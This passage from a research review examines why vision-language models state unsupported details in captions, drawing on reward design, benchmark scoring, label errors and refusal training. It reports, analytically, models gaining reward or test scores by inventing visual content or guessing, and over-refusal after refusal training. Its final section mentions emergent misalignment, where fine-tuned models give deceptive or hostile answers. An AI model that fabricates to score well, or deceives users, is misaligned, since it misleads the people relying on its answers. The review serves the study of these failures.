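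A value near zero means the image made little difference to the word's probability. For LLaVA-1.5, the average fell from 0.39 in the first half of the output to 0.07 in the second. With natural logarithms, this means the image made a typical word about 48% more probable in the first half but only 7% more probable in the second. For Shikra, another older model, the average fell from 1.13 to 0.41.

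The decline could occur even if the model is still using the image. Once a caption says that a woman is holding an infant on a lawn, those words already describe much of the image, so the next words are easier to predict without it. The measure also identified fabricated objects only slightly better than chance. Given one fabricated and one correct word picked at random, it ranks them correctly about 59% of the time.

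Saito and colleagues found that wrong sentences were most common in the second to fourth positions and less common after the sixth. This is evidence against attention fading steadily, but it isn't decisive, because late sentences often sum up the picture and contain fewer details to get wrong. Fabrication began earlier with Zheng and colleagues' cropped images, which also suggests that running out of recognisable content matters more than length.

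Even if attention does fade, this causes errors only if the model keeps writing. Long training captions teach it to keep writing, so this explanation partly depends on annotation conventions.

### Weak vision

Image encoders are the most obvious other cause. Zhai and colleagues reduced fabrication by raising image resolution, and the larger PaliGemma 2 model wrote fewer unsupported sentences than the smaller one after the same fine-tuning on DOCCI. On *ReactBench*, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL counted no better than the 4-billion one, so a larger language model doesn't make up for what the image encoder misses.

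How much of the fabrication comes from annotation depends on the detail. Answering a question about how many cranes are in a photograph requires a number, but a caption can say "a flock of cranes". If the model writes "18 cranes" because its training captions usually give counts, weak vision and the convention are both responsible. No reasonable convention would prevent a model from calling a goat a sheep, since any useful caption has to name the animal.

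Vision can't explain the invented comparisons in radiology reports, where the earlier scan wasn't in the input at all.

### Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning

Many developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can earn it even after inventing what the image shows. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the images matter in such training. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on geometry problems with the normal diagrams, blank images or random diagrams from other problems. In another version, they kept the diagrams but removed the problem text.

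All four versions improved the model's accuracy on normal test problems. In some comparisons, training on corrupted problems beat ordinary training. A higher score after reinforcement learning therefore does not prove that a model has become better at using images.

The result is weaker evidence about captions because Zhang and colleagues studied visual mathematics and reasoning, where a model can improve by reasoning better about the text. Their experiments show that rewarding final answers can reinforce responses with invented visual content, but they don't show that it makes a model describe photographs less accurately.

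*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) gives more direct evidence about captions. It starts with a Qwen3-VL-32B model fine-tuned on captions from Gemini-3-Pro, then compares several rewards while keeping the images, starting model and training settings the same. When a judge gave each caption a single overall score, fabrication fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts. When the judge checked individual claims instead, the captions stayed longer, and one version steadily reduced fabrication without a large increase in omissions. Since all the models had learned from the same captions, the reward must have caused the differences.

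Rewards can also remove hedges that a model learned from captions. The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* treats a hedge as an error when the image supports a definite claim, which is reasonable. But a separate penalty then reduces the reward $R$ according to the number of phrases such as "possibly" and "might be":

$$R \leftarrow R \cdot \exp\big(-c \cdot \max(0,\, n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})\big)$$

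Here $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of such phrases, $n_{\text{free}}$ is an allowance that depends on the caption's length, and $c$ is a constant. The formula does not account for whether the doubt was justified. A model that had learned to write "perhaps the mother" could do so once within the allowance without losing reward, but it would lose reward for hedging every relationship in a family photograph.

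### When guessing scores better

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues offer a more general explanation in two parts, one about learning from text and one about tests. They published a revised version as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Both papers are about text models.

The part about learning shows that a model can make errors even if all its training text is true. It compares writing with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and wrong ones. If $\text{err}$ is the share of a model's output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate when its probabilities are used to do the sorting, then

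$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

$|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and wrong statements, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text. Birthdays have hundreds of wrong dates for each right one and no pattern to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then before any later training the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

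This explanation needs no bad data, but for captions it depends on the convention, so it doesn't compete with the annotation account. Suppose no training caption mentioned a family relationship. A model could then do the sorting task easily by rejecting any caption that mentions one, and the formula would no longer predict errors about relationships. Kalai and colleagues argue that removing false statements and adding admissions of ignorance wouldn't resolve most hallucinations. Their argument concerns text that still states facts of the kind in question, so this example doesn't contradict it.

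The way tests are scored is a serious alternative explanation for fabricated detail. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini even though it got more than three-quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Developers who choose between models by accuracy would favour o4-mini, no matter how carefully the training data was written.

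Kalai and colleagues propose that each question include the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses $L$ points, guessing improves the average score when the chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$. In the park photographs, 80% of the women are mothers, so a model would still score better on average by guessing "mother" if the penalty were one point. Leaving out the relationship would score better only if the penalty exceeded four points.

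Nobody appears to have measured how much of the fabrication in captions comes from this incentive. Captioning scores that measure only coverage create the same incentive, but those that also penalize false statements weaken it.

### What recent models get wrong

The most detailed recent figures come from *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Gemini-3-Pro wrote long captions for 1,000 images, and annotators corrected the factual errors. The table's errors per 100 words are calculated from the published totals.

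| Images | Captions with an error | Errors per 100 words | Most common errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature photographs | 26% | 0.23 | Colour, type of object |
| Charts | 41% | 0.49 | Misread text |
| Software screens | 68% | 0.70 | Misread text |
| Film frames | 88% | 1.43 | Positions of objects |
| Posters | 90% | 1.12 | Positions of objects |

The researchers chose images that were likely to cause errors, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Caption length can't explain the pattern, because captions of charts and software screens were almost equally long. The same model made about six times as many errors per word on film frames as on nature photographs. The prompts differed by type of image, but much of the gap is probably because some images are harder to make out than others.

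Saito and colleagues used more ordinary images and counted how many sentences were wrong. GPT-5 got 6.5% of its sentences wrong and Gemini-3-Pro 7.6% (reported as 6.5% elsewhere in the paper), compared with 26.6% for ShareGPT's captioner, an open model from 2023. At about 4.5 sentences per caption, roughly a quarter of GPT-5's captions would contain at least one error if the errors were independent. For many of the models, the most common errors were about attributes, such as colour and texture. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may make fewer mistakes.

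Most of these errors look like misperception, as do those reported by human checkers in *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), who corrected very long captions drafted by Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.2 and Seed-1.8. The checkers mention models mistaking passing visual effects for solid objects and getting prepositions slightly wrong, though these are examples, not counts.

But these benchmarks are badly suited to finding unwarranted inferences. The prompts in *DetailVerifyBench* asked for verifiable facts, not interpretation. Saito and colleagues labelled a sentence "unknown" if annotators couldn't tell whether it was right, and left it out of the error rate. "A mother holds her baby" would therefore be counted as correct or left out. In *ZINA*, annotators choose from six types of error (objects, attributes, numbers, positions, visible text and named entities), none of which fits a guessed relationship. In the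 *ClaimDiff-RL* test set, a claim counts as fabricated only if the image contradicts it.

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a better rule for this purpose. It counts factual claims that can't be verified from the image as hallucinations, but not expressions of uncertainty. Under this rule, "a mother" is an error but "it looks like a mother" isn't. The same captions could therefore have a low error rate on one benchmark and a high one on another.

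Models do still present interpretations as facts. *CANVAS* (2026) found this in some of the 150 AI descriptions of artworks it examined, and no more than 10% of any model's descriptions signalled uncertainty. Artworks invite interpretation, though, so the 10% figure may not apply to photographs.

### When the reference labels are wrong

Errors in the reference labels can make a model look more or less accurate than it is. Feng and colleagues found that CHAIR counts real objects as fabricated when annotators have left them out. The labels can also include objects that aren't in the image, and then a fabrication counts as correct.

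The yes-or-no benchmark POPE has labelling errors in both directions. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) relabelled its 500 COCO images. Of the questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3% should have been "no" and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Of those whose official answer was "no", only 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. Many of the wrong "yes" labels came from mistaking one object for a similar one, such as a scooter for a motorcycle.

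Correcting the labels and dropping ambiguous questions changed the ranking of the 17 models considerably. The ranking uses F1, averaged over POPE's three sets of questions.

| Model | Answered "yes" on POPE | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 1 | 10 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Llama) | 52.2% | 7 | 16 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 3 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 12 | 2 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 14 | 4 |

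The models that fell had said "yes" more often than those that rose. The wrong labels had counted some of their "yes" answers as correct when the object was absent. On the questions about randomly chosen objects, InternVL2.5-26B's false "yes" answers increased from 60 to 111 after the correction. On balance, POPE had therefore understated fabrication, the opposite of what Feng and colleagues found for CHAIR.

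Relabelling can't settle every case. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024), which also corrected POPE, gives the example of a table with only a bag on it. Even people find it hard to say whether that is a dining table.

Many caption studies use a model as the judge instead, and these judges miss many errors. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Gemini-3.1-Pro had an F1 of 0.66 at locating errors that researchers had inserted into correct captions, but 0.12 at locating errors that Gemini-3-Pro had made. Saito and colleagues measured how often a judge scores a correct sentence higher than a wrong one. Gemini-3-Pro did so 85% of the time for ShareGPT's captions and 54% of the time for its own, where chance is 50%. GPT-5 reached 60% on Gemini's captions, so part of the problem is that stronger models make subtler mistakes.

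### A clean test

To measure the convention's effect, researchers would need to train copies of the same model on the same images, with captions of the same length, and vary only how the captions treat unseen details. One set of captions could use "mother" as a fact, another could use "perhaps the mother", and a third could use "woman" and spend the spare words on something clearly visible. All the models should then get the same later training, or none.

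The researchers would then compare outputs of equal length and have people check them against records of who is in the photographs. They should count guessed relationships, names and fine details separately. Repeating the test with sharper and blurrier images would show how the convention's effect depends on how clearly the model can see the image. Asking the trained models to caption blank images would show how much of each guess comes from the prior alone.

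Yanuka and colleagues came closest to controlling for caption length when they compared removing unknown details with removing random ones, since both versions of LLaVA wrote equally long captions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the one-point difference between the versions at the 5% significance level, a study would need about 35,000 independently judged statements per version. Their comparison also changed which details the training captions included, not whether writers presented guesses as facts.

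Quigley and colleagues came closest to isolating a single convention. They deleted references to earlier scans, but this also removed some current findings. The ReflectCAP comparison used the same images and models, but the caption style varied. *ClaimDiff-RL* kept other conditions fixed, as a clean test requires, but it varied the reward rather than a captioning convention.

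## Does a habit learned from captions affect honesty in other answers?

Training on captions that say "mother" does limited damage if it changes only the captions a model writes. Caption conventions matter much more if this training also makes the model more likely to guess the dose on a blurred medicine label, because people ask vision-language models many questions that aren't requests for captions.

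### Two hypotheses

Under the style hypothesis, a model learns from captions only how to respond to "describe this image." It states relationships in its captions because the training captions did, but it remains as likely as before to say "I can't tell" when a user asks how two people are related. Under the rule hypothesis, the model learns that it may assert things the image doesn't support, and it does so whatever the user asks.

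A habit of asserting unseen details could plausibly stay confined to captions or spread to other answers. The training loss depends on the prompt as well as the image, so a model can learn different behaviour for different prompts. But the same weights produce every answer, so training on captions can also change how the model answers questions.

An intermediate possibility is that the model might learn that women holding babies are mothers, and say so when asked, without becoming more likely to guess about anything else. A good test therefore needs questions about things the training captions never mention. Suppose two copies of a model train on the same park photographs, one with captions that say "mother" and one with captions that say "woman". The table shows how the "mother" copy should differ from the "woman" copy.

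| Request | Style only | Learned association | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Describe this image" | More "mother" | More "mother" | More "mother" |
| "How are they related?" | No difference | More "mother" | More "mother" |
| "What is the infant's name?" | No difference | No difference | More invented names |

### The nearest evidence

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains copies of a model on different caption styles and then counts how often they answer questions the image can't settle. A few studies come close, but most of their questions can be answered from the image.

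*Patch Matters* (2025) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on the model's own detailed captions and, separately, on improved captions, then tested the original and both trained copies on yes-or-no questions from the object benchmark POPE. On the hardest set of questions, accuracy was 82.7% before training, 83.8% with the model's own captions and 84.4% with the improved ones. Compared with the model's own captions, the improved ones helped it find more objects that were present but didn't reduce false reports of absent ones. The published scores imply that both trained copies wrongly said "yes" to about 10.7% of questions about absent objects, compared with about 13% before training. This fits the style hypothesis, but the two sets of captions may have contained similar numbers of unsupported details.

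Other results are mixed. LLaVA's POPE score fell when Chen and colleagues trained it on a stronger model's descriptions, so a change of captions can affect answers to questions. A learned association between objects or a general rule could explain the drop equally well. Yue and colleagues' modified loss greatly reduced fabrication in captions but barely changed the POPE score.

*HalluciDoctor* (2023) removed unsupported phrases from the data used to train LLaVA. With a moderate filter, the CHAIR score for fabricated objects fell from 21.7% to 13.8%, and the score on MME, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose from 1,149 to 1,207. With the strictest filter, CHAIR was about the same at 13.6%, but the MME score fell to 739. Evidently, a model can get worse at answering questions while its captions stay about as accurate. Zhai and colleagues likewise found that yes-or-no tests and captions rank models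 differently. *CycleCap* (2026) trained models only on captioning and found that their scores on question benchmarks stayed about the same, but the training was meant to improve captions, not to vary how much guesswork they contained.

The most suggestive result concerns questions with false premises. In *Describe, Don't Ask*, Shen, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model by having a copy that sees an enlarged part of an image correct a copy that sees the whole image. Earlier versions of this method used questions about each part, all of them about things that were really there. Shen and colleagues replaced the questions with general requests to describe colours, counts, text and other details. When they asked about a bicycle in a picture of a scooter, or oranges in a picture of strawberries, the question-trained models described the absent object, while the caption-trained model said what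 was there.

Shen and colleagues give only examples of this, without counts. They also compared captions with questions rather than careful captions with careless ones, and the model wrote the captions itself. Still, if the pattern holds, an unstated regularity in training data can change when a model accepts a claim. Nobody told the question-trained models to trust the premise of a question, but they may have learned to do so from examples in which the premise was always true.

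### Questions an image can't answer

Honesty benchmarks measure how often models guess, whatever the cause. For *MoHoBench*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025) collected 12,158 questions about 2,334 images. The questions are of four types:

- Questions that need outside context, such as why elephants have gathered by the water.
- Questions with a false premise, such as one about a blizzard that isn't in the picture.
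- Subjective or philosophical questions.
- Questions too vague to answer, such as one about "the thing".

The 28 models refused an average of 21.3% of the questions. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision refused most often, at 55.3%, and QVQ-72B least often, at 7.4%. Size explained little of the variation, since a 4.2-billion-parameter Phi model refused 30% of the questions.

The average probably exaggerates the problem. Zhu and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of five strong models had tried to answer it, which removed many of the questions that models handle well. A third of the remaining questions are subjective, such as whether a scene evokes the interconnectedness of living beings, and a model that answers one with an opinion hasn't necessarily fabricated anything.

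In another, more worrying test, they added random noise to some of the images, and the models generally refused less often even though they could make out less. A model that tracked how much it could make out would have refused more often.

*Knowing What Not to Answer* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) introduced KoNA, a newer benchmark with a category for questions that presume a relationship, role or intention the image can't confirm, as in the case of the mother. Models can pass by saying they can't verify it or by offering a guess clearly presented as one. Another category covers details hidden by blur, distance or an obstacle, like the time on the wristwatch. The table gives the share of single questions that models handled correctly.

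| Model | Relationships, roles and intentions | Hidden details | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B | 39% | 42% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52% | 80% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 58% | 63% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 39% | 47% | 78% |

Three of the four models did worst on relationships, roles and intentions. We would expect this if they had learned from captions that state such things freely, but novels and news stories also state them freely, so captions may not be the cause. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may do better.

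Part of the problem is how models behave by default. Telling them when to correct, hedge or refuse raised GPT-5's score on relationships from 34% to 57% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's from 52% to 86%. Similarly, in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) found that adding one instruction to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised the refusal rate on MoHoBench questions by 19 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the instruction came before or after the question.

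*OneScene-Bench* (2026) found that how often a model refuses to answer can depend heavily on the type of question. It asked models about images without supplying them. Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B never refused. Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 counting questions.

These results make it unlikely that a model applies a single rule about unsupported assertion everywhere. Gemma's honesty norm for counting was almost the opposite of its norm for spatial questions. This broadly favours the style hypothesis, because models seem to learn separate habits for separate kinds of request. Captions could still make a model slightly more likely to guess in general.

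### Training models to say "I can't tell"

Researchers have studied the reverse direction more thoroughly, by training models to admit ignorance when answering questions. If this training also made the models' captions more careful, a general rule covering both tasks would seem more likely.

Fine-tuning on refusals easily changes a model's answers. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on equal numbers of refusals and other examples, and its refusal rate on MoHoBench rose from 28.9% to 98.9%. However, the average score for its stated reasons fell from 7.0 to 3.1 out of 10, so it had learned to refuse but not to explain what was missing. Suresh and colleagues trained three models in four ways, and in some versions about a third of the responses mixed refusal with an attempt to answer.

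The researchers also asked every trained model to describe each of 176 images, and none refused. This is reassuring, since a model that wouldn't describe ordinary photographs would be useless. But they didn't check whether the descriptions were true. A model could refuse to say how a woman and a baby are related when asked directly, then call her the mother when asked to describe the picture.

KoNA comes closer to captioning because it includes compound questions, which combine something the image shows with something it doesn't. The model has to answer the first part and decline to answer the second, much as a careful caption writer describes only what is visible. Kim and colleagues trained two small models on 1,300 examples, most of them compound. On compound questions about relationships, roles and intentions, InternVL3-2B improved from 12% to 93% and Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 16% to 89%.

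The training had to include some questions that the image fully answers. Without them, InternVL3-2B's accuracy on such questions fell from 77% to 38%. Accuracy was 70% when the training included them and was followed by reinforcement learning.

But even a compound question names the doubtful detail, while a request to describe an image leaves the model to recognise for itself that "mother" needs support from the image. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) warns that models can often recognise an unanswerable question from its wording alone. A model that had learned to refuse based on such wording would find no cue in "describe this image".

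A few studies did find that the benefit extended to other tasks. Song and colleagues report that their "I don't know" training also worked on medical and perceptual questions. Chandu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certainly Uncertain*, found that training on their pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions improved results on other refusal tests and reduced hallucination. They also point out that most internet data, including alt text, describes situations without uncertainty, so models are rarely trained on examples of admitted doubt.

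Only one of these studies has a result for captions. *GHOST* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on yes-or-no questions about objects, using 3,000 images, half of them designed to make models report objects that weren't there. Scores improved on POPE and CHAIR, so training on questions made the captions more accurate about objects. CHAIR doesn't measure other details, and the model may have become better at recognising objects without becoming more cautious about anything else.

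How far the effect spreads also depends on the training. For *FINER*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) took phrases from PixMo-Cap captions, changed one detail in some of them, and trained models to prefer answers that caught the change. On one benchmark, the share of InternVL3.5-8B's open-ended answers that contained hallucinations fell from 19% to 14%. When the training used only examples about relations between objects, the model's score for judging claims about relations rose from 49.8% to 66.7%, but its score for judging claims about objects fell from 74.2% to 69.2%.

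Developers can also filter a model's answers without changing the model. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) describes a filter that replaces doubtful answers with "none of the above". At its most cautious setting, the filter raised correct abstention by 7.3 percentage points without losing any correct answers. Models given ordinary refusal training abstained more often but lost more correct answers. The filter works only where "none of the above" is one of the choices, so it can't remove "mother" from a caption.

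### Developers' rules on guessing about people

Developers have written rules for some of the inferences that caption writers make freely. OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) system card* (2023), on an early vision model, covers ungrounded inferences, which are conclusions that the image and the user's text don't justify. OpenAI had the model refuse requests for such inferences about people. It called this conservative and hoped that later models could answer some questions about people in low-risk contexts.

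In the one relevant test result the card gives, the share of refusals of these requests that were in the correct style rose from 7.5% to 50%. OpenAI counted a refusal as correct in style if it was short and concise, so the figure measures how the model worded its refusals, not how often it guessed.

OpenAI's *gpt 4o system card* lists ungrounded inference and sensitive traits among the topics its outside testers covered, this time including speech. A Chinese-language guide to the card, *论文专题讲解:GPT-4o System Card* (2025), summarises the rules for speech. The model should refuse to make guesses that the audio can't support, but it may comment in hedged language on traits the audio plausibly indicates, such as an accent. This resembles the difference between writing "a mother" and "perhaps the mother". OpenAI has since replaced both models, and current rules may differ.

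Captions often include guesses about what an image doesn't show, such as the guesses about ethnicity and occupation in Flickr30k. A developer who trains on such captions and later trains the model to refuse such guesses is teaching it two conflicting standards. Under the style hypothesis, the model could learn both, one for captions and one for questions.

The rules also have gaps. They mainly cover sensitive traits, and few people would put "mother" in that category, so a model could follow them and still guess at family relationships. They also mostly concern what users request, while a caption writer volunteers the relationship. OpenAI noticed a similar problem with open-ended prompts. When testers asked GPT-4V to advise a woman in a picture, its answer focused on body weight and body positivity, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. KoNA's category for relationships, roles and intentions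 fits the caption problem better, because it calls for questioning or hedging any unverified relationship.

### Narrow fine-tuning as an analogy

Some research on text models makes the rule hypothesis more plausible. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user have also given deceptive or hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about models that process images. Caution can spread too. *R-Tuning* (2023) found that text models trained to refuse questions beyond their knowledge also refused in other tasks, and called this a "meta-skill".

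Captions are very different from insecure code, though. Code with a hidden flaw harms the person who asked for it, and the broad change in the model's behavior largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the flawed code as material for a security class. The effect therefore depended on the purpose the examples implied as well as on their content. The word "mother" in a caption implies no harmful purpose. Most readers would take it as an ordinary description, and it is often true.

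Gekhman and colleagues' experiment with unfamiliar facts is a closer parallel, because the training answers were true and harmless and the model still got worse at other types of question. But both the training and the test used short factual questions. Nobody has tested whether the effect would carry over from captions to questions.
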